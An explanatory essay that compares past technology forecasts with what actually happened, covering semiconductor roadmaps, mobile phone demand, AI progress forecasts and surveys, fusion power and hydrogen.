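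The roadmap's forecasts took years to reflect the slowdown in clock speeds. The 2005 edition still forecast growth of about 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition was the first to list a limit on power among the reasons for slower growth, and it cut the forecast to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. At that rate, clock speeds would have reached 8 GHz in 2014, when POWER8 reached 5 GHz. By 2011 the forecast growth rate was 4%.

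The roadmap's defence resembles the one energy agencies make for their scenarios. Its introduction says that contributors wrote the roadmap "in the spirit of a challenge", and that treating every number as certain "would be a serious mistake". The overall targets were meant to keep up the historical pace and counteract individual working groups' tendency to be cautious. During the investigation, Dennard was asked whether the early clock figures reflected bad forecasting or ambitious targets, and he replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts".

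Other people did treat these numbers as forecasts. Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* cites the 2002 roadmap as its source of "data" for 2001 to 2016. Engineers outside the roadmap expected much the same. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter from when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz within five years, which matches a doubling every three years. The overestimate was therefore common at the time, whatever the roadmap's purpose.

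### What the current roadmap projects

Roadmaps now forecast much slower shrinking. The engineers' association IEEE publishes the successor to the ITRS, the *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the Belgian research centre imec expects a new generation of chips about every three years until 2038.

The names of these generations no longer describe a size. In today's "2-nanometre" generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. Imec expects that spacing to shrink to 42 nanometres around 2030 and stay there until about 2036, because further gains will come from stacking transistors on top of each other. A common measure of density is the gate spacing multiplied by the height of a standard circuit block. Imec expects this area to fall from about 6,340 square nanometres now to 1,950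 in 2038. Density would then double roughly every seven years, whereas the 2001 roadmap assumed it would double every three.

Recent products are a little behind even this schedule. Imec lists a block height of 132 nanometres for the current generation, but Intel's newest process has a block height of 160 nanometres at best and a gate spacing of 50 nanometres, so its blocks take up about a quarter more area. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl". Similar warnings in 1999 and 2001 were premature, but this one describes a slowdown that has already happened.

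### Did firms make the forecasts come true?

Transistor forecasts may have been accurate partly because the industry organised itself around them. A chip factory needs equipment, materials and design software from many companies at the same time, and with a shared schedule each company knows when to be ready. Kahng claims in his slides that without such coordination the industry "cannot progress". If so, a roadmap is partly a plan, and its accuracy is weaker evidence of foresight. The same applies to the sequencing targets that the National Institutes of Health paid researchers to meet.

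Coordination can't be the whole explanation. Moore's first forecast came true 17 years before the first roadmap. Progress outpaced the 1994 roadmap, perhaps because a published schedule gives each company a date to beat. Coordination also didn't make the clock speed forecasts accurate, even though they came from the same experts and the same document as the transistor count forecasts.

The clearest failure was in forecasting the size of wafers, the silicon discs on which companies make chips. Larger wafers lower the cost per chip, but every equipment supplier has to change its machines at once, so a shared plan should help most here. The first roadmap forecast wafers of up to 400 millimetres by 2007, and the 2001 edition forecast 450 millimetres by 2013. In 2016 the leading factories were still using 300-millimetre wafers. Coordination probably helped companies keep to a pace that physics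 and their budgets allowed, but it could not let them meet targets that were unaffordable or impossible.

### Demand for phones and computers

The best-known forecast about mobile phones is too poorly sourced to use. In the usual version, told in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told the phone company AT&T in 1980 that hardly any Americans would have a mobile phone by 2000. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* applies the same forecast to the whole world. The earliest version found is in a mid-1990s article by two marketing professors, Sheth and Sisodia. They attribute the forecast to Bell Labs, AT&T's own research arm, about a decade before their article, and cite no document. Somebody in or around AT&T may well have made a very low forecast, but these accounts are not enough to establish who made it or when.

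Other evidence points the same way. RCR Wireless News' *Recapping 15 years of cellular history*, a trade paper's retrospective, says that many early forecasts put the number of US subscribers below 1 million in 1990. The industry passed 1 million at least two years before then, less than four years after its commercial launch in October 1983. After ten years it had more than 13 million. Analysts joked about the old forecasts on the tenth anniversary and then, according to RCR Wireless News, made new ones that were just as far off. By 1998 there were more than 60 million subscribers.

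In Australia the national phone company, Telecom, launched its service in 1987 and forecast 200,000 users within a decade. Corner (2013), a blog post by a writer who remembered the launch, says it passed 250,000 in 1991. (Corner puts this less than three years after the launch, which doesn't fit those dates, but on either count the forecast was much too low.)

The early US forecasts assumed that only 1% or 2% of people would ever subscribe to mobile phone service, which was reasonable when the phone was an expensive business tool. By Sheth and Sisodia's account, a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, and the typical subscriber spent $197 a month. Ten years later, basic phones cost less than $100 and many companies gave them away with a contract. Cheaper chips had helped to turn the phone into a mass-market product. Even Sheth and Sisodia, who wrote to correct such caution, called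 it conservative to expect "well over 100 million" subscribers worldwide by 1998, when the actual number was more than 300 million.

Mobile phones may also have had an overoptimistic phase. In 1945 E. K. Jett of the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, promised in the *Saturday Evening Post* that millions of citizens would soon be using "handie-talkies". Ordinary Americans waited nearly four decades for them, partly because regulators favoured television in allocating radio frequencies. This looks like Amara's law, but Jett's "soon" did not specify a target year.

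The evidence usually cited for computers is worse. IBM's Thomas Watson is credited with saying that the world would need only about five computers, but the remark has no known source. The phone forecasts are also a biased sample, because people retell the ones whose outcomes were surprising.

The 2001 forecasts were far too high for clock speeds but not for transistor counts. As with solar power, the technology's age can't explain the difference, because both forecasts were about the same chips. A physical limit affected speed much more than size. Phone forecasts were too low because the forecasters' ceilings did not allow for falling prices and a changing market. The direction of the error again depended on what people were forecasting, although a set of forecasts from 1967 that covered many fields was most accurate in computing and communication.

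## Did artificial intelligence forecasts change sign?

Early forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), which began in the 1950s, include some of the most famous overestimates of any technology. Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and programming. But in roughly the same years, many people expected AI to replace drivers and radiologists much sooner than it could.

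Some AI forecasts are about a particular task, such as winning at chess. Others are about human-level AI, which roughly means a machine that can do any work as well as people can. Most experts don't think human-level AI exists yet, so even sensible forecasts of its date can so far have proved only too early, not too late. Forecasts about particular tasks are therefore a fairer test.

### What the first researchers expected

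On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk at an operations research conference that he had written with Allen Newell. Both were AI pioneers. The printed version, Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, critics would find real beauty in music written by a computer, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or descriptions of them.

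The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). The theorem prediction took even longer. In the 1960s a leading researcher praised a program for a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), traced the proof back to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score.

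Simon never disowned the four predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is a defensible view of what computers would eventually do, but the predictions were about the next ten years.

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and dated the peak of excitement about AI to 1956–1973.

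| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion by 1967 | 1997 |
| Herbert Gelernter, IBM | 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | They did not |
| I.J. Good, mathematician | 1962 | A machine that can design better machines, and so transform science, by 1978 | No such machine by 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Not solved by the 1990s |
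| Good | 1970 | A machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years | No such machine by 2004 |

Good's target was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. Like the solar forecasters of the 1980s, Good corrected in the right direction but by too little. These errors also count against the horizon version of Amara's law, because the same generation of forecasters overestimated what AI would achieve by both 1967 and 2000, and the second date was more than 30 years ahead.

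Some of the most quoted forecasts are misleading, though. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would, within 20 years, be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical settings and in services that depend on face-to-face contact, and that prediction has held up well.

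Other researchers were more cautious. Licklider, who stated a version of Amara's law before Amara did, estimated in 1960 that people would have about 15 years to work in partnership with computers before machines could think alone, but added that the figure "may be 10 or 500". In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, of whom 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. About six in ten were too optimistic, since they expected it by 2022, but the typical answer was much more cautious than Good's or Minsky's.

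Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1963 that prophecies are usually "far too conservative" because people extend a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. He was right about this bias, which psychologists measured in the 1970s. But most published AI forecasts from those years were far too high, which shows that exponential growth bias matters little when forecasters have no measured trend to extend.

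After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. Muehlhauser thinks they had learned from the failures of the 1960s. A second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. In 1984 senior researchers were already warning that high expectations could end in an "AI winter". The collection Muehlhauser examined includes only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. Saffo's account of technologists who lose heart suggests that disappointment would have made researchers too pessimistic in these years, but there are too few forecasts to tell.

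### The critic who was right for a while

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. The paper describes dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. Government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but the translations were still poor.

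Dreyfus explained this by sorting intelligent activity into four kinds. He argued that computers could handle simple association, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and formal systems simple enough to calculate, such as noughts and crosses. They could make only a little progress in complex formal systems, such as chess and Go, which have too many possibilities to check, and none in everyday activities that depend on context, such as understanding ordinary language. Researchers had succeeded in the two easy kinds and assumed that continued progress would lead to the other two. Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near".

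Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's argument to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh agree that Dreyfus was the better forecaster in 1965 but say he pushed his conclusions to extremes. Computers now beat everyone at chess and Go, and ordinary language is one of the things AI handles best. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

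Dreyfus mistook the limits of the programs of the 1960s for the limits of digital computers. He quoted Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a different kind of machine, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has a describable job. Today's neural networks fit that description quite well, but they run as software on ordinary digital chips.

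If you put Simon and Dreyfus together, you get Amara's law, but each of them made only one of the two mistakes.

### How unrepresentative are the surviving forecasts?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it was about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

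Forecasters' errors would change sign even if they always predicted that human-level AI was 20 years away. If it arrives in 2040, predictions of "20 years" made before 2020 were too early, and those made afterwards were too late. This would look exactly like the maturity version of Amara's law, but it wouldn't help forecasters, who would need to know the arrival date to tell whether the switch had happened.

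Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts look the same as everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI put the arrival of strong AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

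The sample is narrow. Of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined from an edited version of the same collection, 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that commissioned the search had close ties to the last two groups. A different search might have found quite different forecasts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from these.

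AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has tried to estimate the size of the bias. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys, which more people answer, and finds that the statements put human-level AI earlier by less than a decade. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that researchers' forecasts are too early by on the order of decades, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. Both estimates show only how optimistic one group is relative to another, like Tichy's comparison of experts in Germany and Austria, because nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

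### Large surveys since 2012

Surveys of researchers are less affected by who chooses to publish forecasts. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the three surveys, the last of which had 2,778 respondents.

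The researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when they could do every occupation.

| Survey year | Even odds of AI doing every task | Even odds of AI doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

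The dates themselves mean little. The two questions are nearly the same, because an occupation is made of tasks, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, the half of respondents asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while the half asked for the chance by given years gave answers that implied 34. That gap is bigger than the 13-year change that made the news. The change is probably real, though, because the surveys used the same questions each time.

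The 39 questions about individual tasks are more useful. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. In 2023 they gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, their dates were on average one year earlier than in 2022. But 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

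The table compares some of the forecast dates with what has happened. Nobody has formally judged when each task became feasible, so the last column is approximate. The 2016 forecasts come from AI Impacts' report on that survey.

| Task | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About right |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Feasible by 2023 |
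| Write simple Python code to a specification | 2022 | about 2027 | Feasible by 2023 |
| Build a payment website; adapt a language model | 2023 | by 2028 | Feasible by 2026 |
| Solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | 2023 | after 2033 | September 2026 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet in general use |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2016 | 2049 | Open |
| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Open |

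Researchers mostly underestimated progress in writing, programming and mathematics, but they seem to have overestimated progress in driving. Between the 2016 survey and later ones, their forecast dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants moved later, while their date for automating the work of AI researchers moved earlier.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

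### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts of feasibility. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, which consists of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives the actual June 2022 score as 50.3%, so nearly all the progress they had expected by 2025 came in less than a year. Forecasters in a larger 2022 tournament also underestimated scores on MATH, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

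Forecasts for 2025 did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and mostly working in or near AI, with the year-end results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
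| Fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

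These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, which many experts would have called hype. Yet their benchmark forecasts were roughly right, with small errors in both directions, and they badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But many of them assumed revenue would only double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. It actually grew almost fivefold. The only thing they clearly overestimated was how much the public would worry.

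Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which some readers had dismissed as company hype, also underestimated progress.

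### The expert panel and the length of tasks

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has surveyed a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel's forecasts of test scores quickly went out of date. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The benchmark's questions change every few months, so later scores could be lower.

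Something similar happened with the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

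The forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which was reasonable and close to the long-run rate that METR had published a year earlier. At that pace, eight-hour tasks would come around September 2027, but the same experts expected them in 2030 and superforecasters expected them in 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, so the experts expected the doubling time to lengthen from seven months to nearly three years, starting almost at once. The International Energy Agency's flat solar projections had a similarly sudden break.

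Other forecasters expected AI to advance quickly. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By November 2026 the group thought the scenario had been too slow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's effect on the speed of AI research five months ahead of the scenario, relying on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Before this, the group's most bullish member had given even odds of AI replacing a company's human researchers before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

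The two gradings measure different things, so they do not show that the scenario was first too fast and then too slow. METR's estimate is also imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The group had already moved away from extrapolating the trend in task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, or whether the trend should speed up, and that different answers lead to very different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

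The panel's long-range forecasts have changed much less than the test scores. In its June 2026 update, the median forecast for when AI will outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Leaders of AI companies predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier, between 2026 and 2029 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### Mathematics in 2026

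In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The news site Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One event can't refute a probability, but people who saw a 30% chance of AI solving or helping to solve one of these problems by 2040 saw it happen twice, more than 13 years before then. In 2023 AI researchers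 had expected it to take more than ten years.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala contrasted "grind", progress that comes from lots of work and money and is fairly easy to predict, with insight, which is not. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example and remarked that its age suggested it was probably not about to be solved. They were right, since it remained unsolved for another 14 years. The distinction now looks weaker, because the Navier–Stokes solution was an insight that came from running a very large number of agents.

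### Drivers, radiologists and programmers

While test scores were beating forecasts, several forecasts about work were failing. In 2016 several major carmakers promised cars that would drive themselves by 2021, at least in some areas, without a human ready to take over. Ari Allyn-Feuer, a biologist who builds AI systems, wrote that year that they would not manage it, because a car has to handle many rare situations. The carmakers missed the date, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) recall in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and was not one of those carmakers, did open a driverless taxi service in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix.

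Allyn-Feuer's scepticism about cars may not carry over to AI in general. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do almost all valuable work at human cost. They multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% for cheap enough computing to 95% for avoiding a depression, with 60% for finding the right algorithms. The forecast has 17 years to run and depends on cheap robots and the absence of wars, so AI's progress in mathematics doesn't refute it.

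Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as missed. Hinton's statement combined a forecast about how well AI would read scans with one about whether hospitals would need radiologists. By about 2020, AI matched radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms. But radiologists do much more than that, and hospitals still need them.

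Of the five forecasts the site has settled, four were overestimates, including claims that AI would write 90% of code and join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions it can find, which are likely to be the boldest. Some of the misses were only slightly early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Programmers can even misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In 2025 METR paid 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked economists and AI researchers, who expected it to cut the time by nearly 40%.

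METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first experiment were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers now refused to do tasks without AI and so dropped out of the comparison. The original forecast of 24% was too high in early 2025 but may have been about right, or too low, a year later.

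### One change of sign or two errors at once?

Forecasts of what AI can do on well-defined intellectual tasks switched once from overoptimism to underestimation. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected AI achievements in chess and mathematics decades too early, while forecasters in the 2020s expected achievements in mathematics and programming years too late. The forecasts of 2016 fall somewhere in between. The switch can't be dated more precisely because so few people published dated forecasts between the early 1970s and 2012.

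Even this change may partly reflect who was forecasting. The early overestimates came from people building the machines, while the recent underestimates came from broad panels and professional forecasters. The heads of AI companies are the closest modern equivalents of Simon, and by Todd's count they are still a little too optimistic. Repeated surveys of similar people avoid this problem, but the longest series covers only 2016 to 2023.

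Since 2016, some forecasts have been too low while others have been too high. The difference between capability and practical effect doesn't fully explain this, because revenue is a practical effect and even the most bullish forecasters guessed only half the actual revenue. Customers could pay for a chatbot the day it came out. Replacing a driver or a radiologist also requires reliability in rare cases, regulators' approval and reorganised workplaces, and forecasters who were right about the software kept overlooking these requirements.

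A single date for human-level AI is harder to interpret because AI's abilities are uneven. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that models' scores on a test of real programming problems rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, while the best model could read an analogue clock only about half the time. A forecaster in 2020 who expected AI to be equally good at both tasks by 2026 would have been too low on programming and too high on clock reading, even if the average was accurate.

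## What do wider samples and failed technologies show?

Solar panels, DNA sequencing, computer chips and AI all became important, which is largely why people still look up the old forecasts about them. That makes them a poor sample for testing Amara's law, because forecasts can turn out too low only for technologies that succeed.

Suppose forecasters predict, for each of 100 new technologies, that 5% of households will use it after 10 years and 10% after 20. Ten of the technologies take off, and nobody ever buys the other 90.

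| | Forecast | Each of the 10 successes | Each of the 90 failures | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Year 20 | 10% | 60% | 0% | 6% |

A historian who studied only the ten successes would find the switch that Amara's law describes, with forecasts five times too high for year 10 and six times too low for year 20. The switch appears only because the failures are left out, since across all 100 technologies the forecasts were too high on average for both years.

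The law would also have been bad advice. Raising all 100 forecasts for year 20, in the belief that people always underestimate the long run, would have made 90 of them worse, as well as the average.

A collection of failures has the opposite bias, and a technology that has failed so far may yet succeed. Fusion, hydrogen and cultured meat are late as of 2026. They can show that early overoptimism sometimes lasts for decades, but not that it is permanent.

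### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In Physics Today's *Fusion powers future*, a contributor with 60 years' experience of plasma physics recalls that a reactor was expected in 10 years when the research programmes were 10 years old, and in 30 years when they were 30 years old. The contributor writes that a commercially viable reactor could now be more than 50 years away. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) plots past predictions against the years when they were made, and reports that no reactor is operating after more than half a century of promises.

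Expectations about fusion have varied more than the joke suggests. Takeda (2023) reviewed published claims about when fusion would arrive and found that scientists were optimistic until the 1980s, pessimistic from the 1990s to the 2000s, and confident again after 2010. They were most pessimistic about a demonstration plant in 2006, when they thought it was 29.2 years away, and about commercial power in 2001, when they thought it was 53 years away.

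In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, Takeda, who is also chief strategist at a fusion start-up, says that across the 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, the expected wait for fusion fell from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years now. Because the wait shrank by only 10.5 years while about 20 years passed, the expected date still slipped by nine or ten years, from the early 2030s to about 2040, though Takeda calls the shorter wait progress.

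The dip in the 2000s resembles the discouragement that Saffo describes among technologists just before a take-off. But it would count as an underestimate only if a demonstration plant ran before about 2035 or commercial power arrived before about 2054. Neither date has come, and any prediction whose date passes before fusion works is an overestimate.

Some old dates were conditional, like the solar scenarios. According to *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021), a 1976 plan for developing one type of fusion estimated that the work would take 11 years at about $9 billion a year, 14 years at $4.5 billion or 26 years at $3 billion. Annual funding then fell until about 1997. The plan's dates of 1987, 1990 and 2002 all passed without fusion power, but because nobody supplied the money, the missed dates are weak evidence of how well the planners judged the physics.

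Private companies have fewer excuses, since they were describing their own plans. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several promises that have expired:

- Helion predicted scientific breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel, by 2017.
- Tri Alpha expected a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020.
- In 2014 Lockheed promised a small prototype power plant in five years and a commercial application within a decade.

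Manheimer, who expects all the fusion start-ups to fail, set out to list missed promises, so the list can't show how often such promises are missed.

The Physics Today contributor warns against writing fusion off. People used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, too, was always 30 years away, but it now drives hundreds of spacecraft. A list of perpetually late technologies compiled a few decades ago might well have included both.

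### Hydrogen

Hydrogen is already a large industry, but most of it is made from fossil fuels and used in refining and chemicals. The forecasts that failed were about making it cleanly and about new uses, such as cars and heating. Hopes for a hydrogen economy have risen in three waves since the 1970s, and the first two ended in disappointment. In *Why Hydrogen Cars Are Being Outsold by Ferraris*, Johnson and Staffell (2025) found that production grew by only about 3% a year, less than oil companies, campaigners and academics had projected over the past 50 years. If disappointment had made forecasters too cautious, the forecasts that followed should have been too low.

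Japan's targets for fuel-cell cars, which run on hydrogen, are the clearest dated example of overoptimism. Automotive Industries' *Asia Report* describes a national plan from the early 2000s to sell 50,000 of these cars by 2010 and 5 million by 2020. The government later cut the 2020 target to 40,000. IPHE (2020), an intergovernmental partnership on hydrogen, put the actual number in September 2020 at 3,947, about a tenth of the reduced target.

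The 5 million should not be counted as what Japanese experts believed. An official at the ministry behind the plan told Automotive Industries at the time that "the arithmetic works against them". If a few hundred people bought the cars in each of the first two years, sales would then have to exceed 10,000 a year to reach even the 2010 target. Someone in the government had made a good forecast, even though the published one was bad.

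Academic scenarios were optimistic too. *Are Scenarios of Hydrogen Vehicle Adoption Optimistic?* (2015) compared 24 scenarios from 20 studies with 11 cases in which cars using an alternative fuel or power source had entered a market. In all but one scenario, hydrogen cars spread faster than hybrids had in Japan, the most successful market for hybrids. Johnson and Staffell report that by 2023 battery cars were outselling hydrogen cars by about 1,000 to 1.

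Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, has a more precise record because companies announce each plant's size and start date. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects announced for 2023 and measured the capacity of their electrolysers, the machines that split the water.

| Capacity due to start in 2023 | GW |
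|---|---|
| Announced by 2021 | 4.3 |
| Announced by 2022 | 2.6 |
| Announced by 2023 | 1.0 |
| Actually running on time | 0.3 |

Only 7% of the originally announced capacity arrived on schedule, up from 6% the year before. Of the capacity that companies had announced by 2021, 86% was late and 14% was no longer in the database. Forecasts improved as the date approached, but even those from 2023 were more than three times the actual figure.

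The pandemic, Europe's energy crisis and rising interest rates may explain part of this, and Odenweller and Ueckerdt say it will take some years to tell whether these were exceptional. Ueckerdt's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, an update with data from 2025, shows no improvement, with 4% of capacity on time, or 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW that companies had announced only a year earlier.

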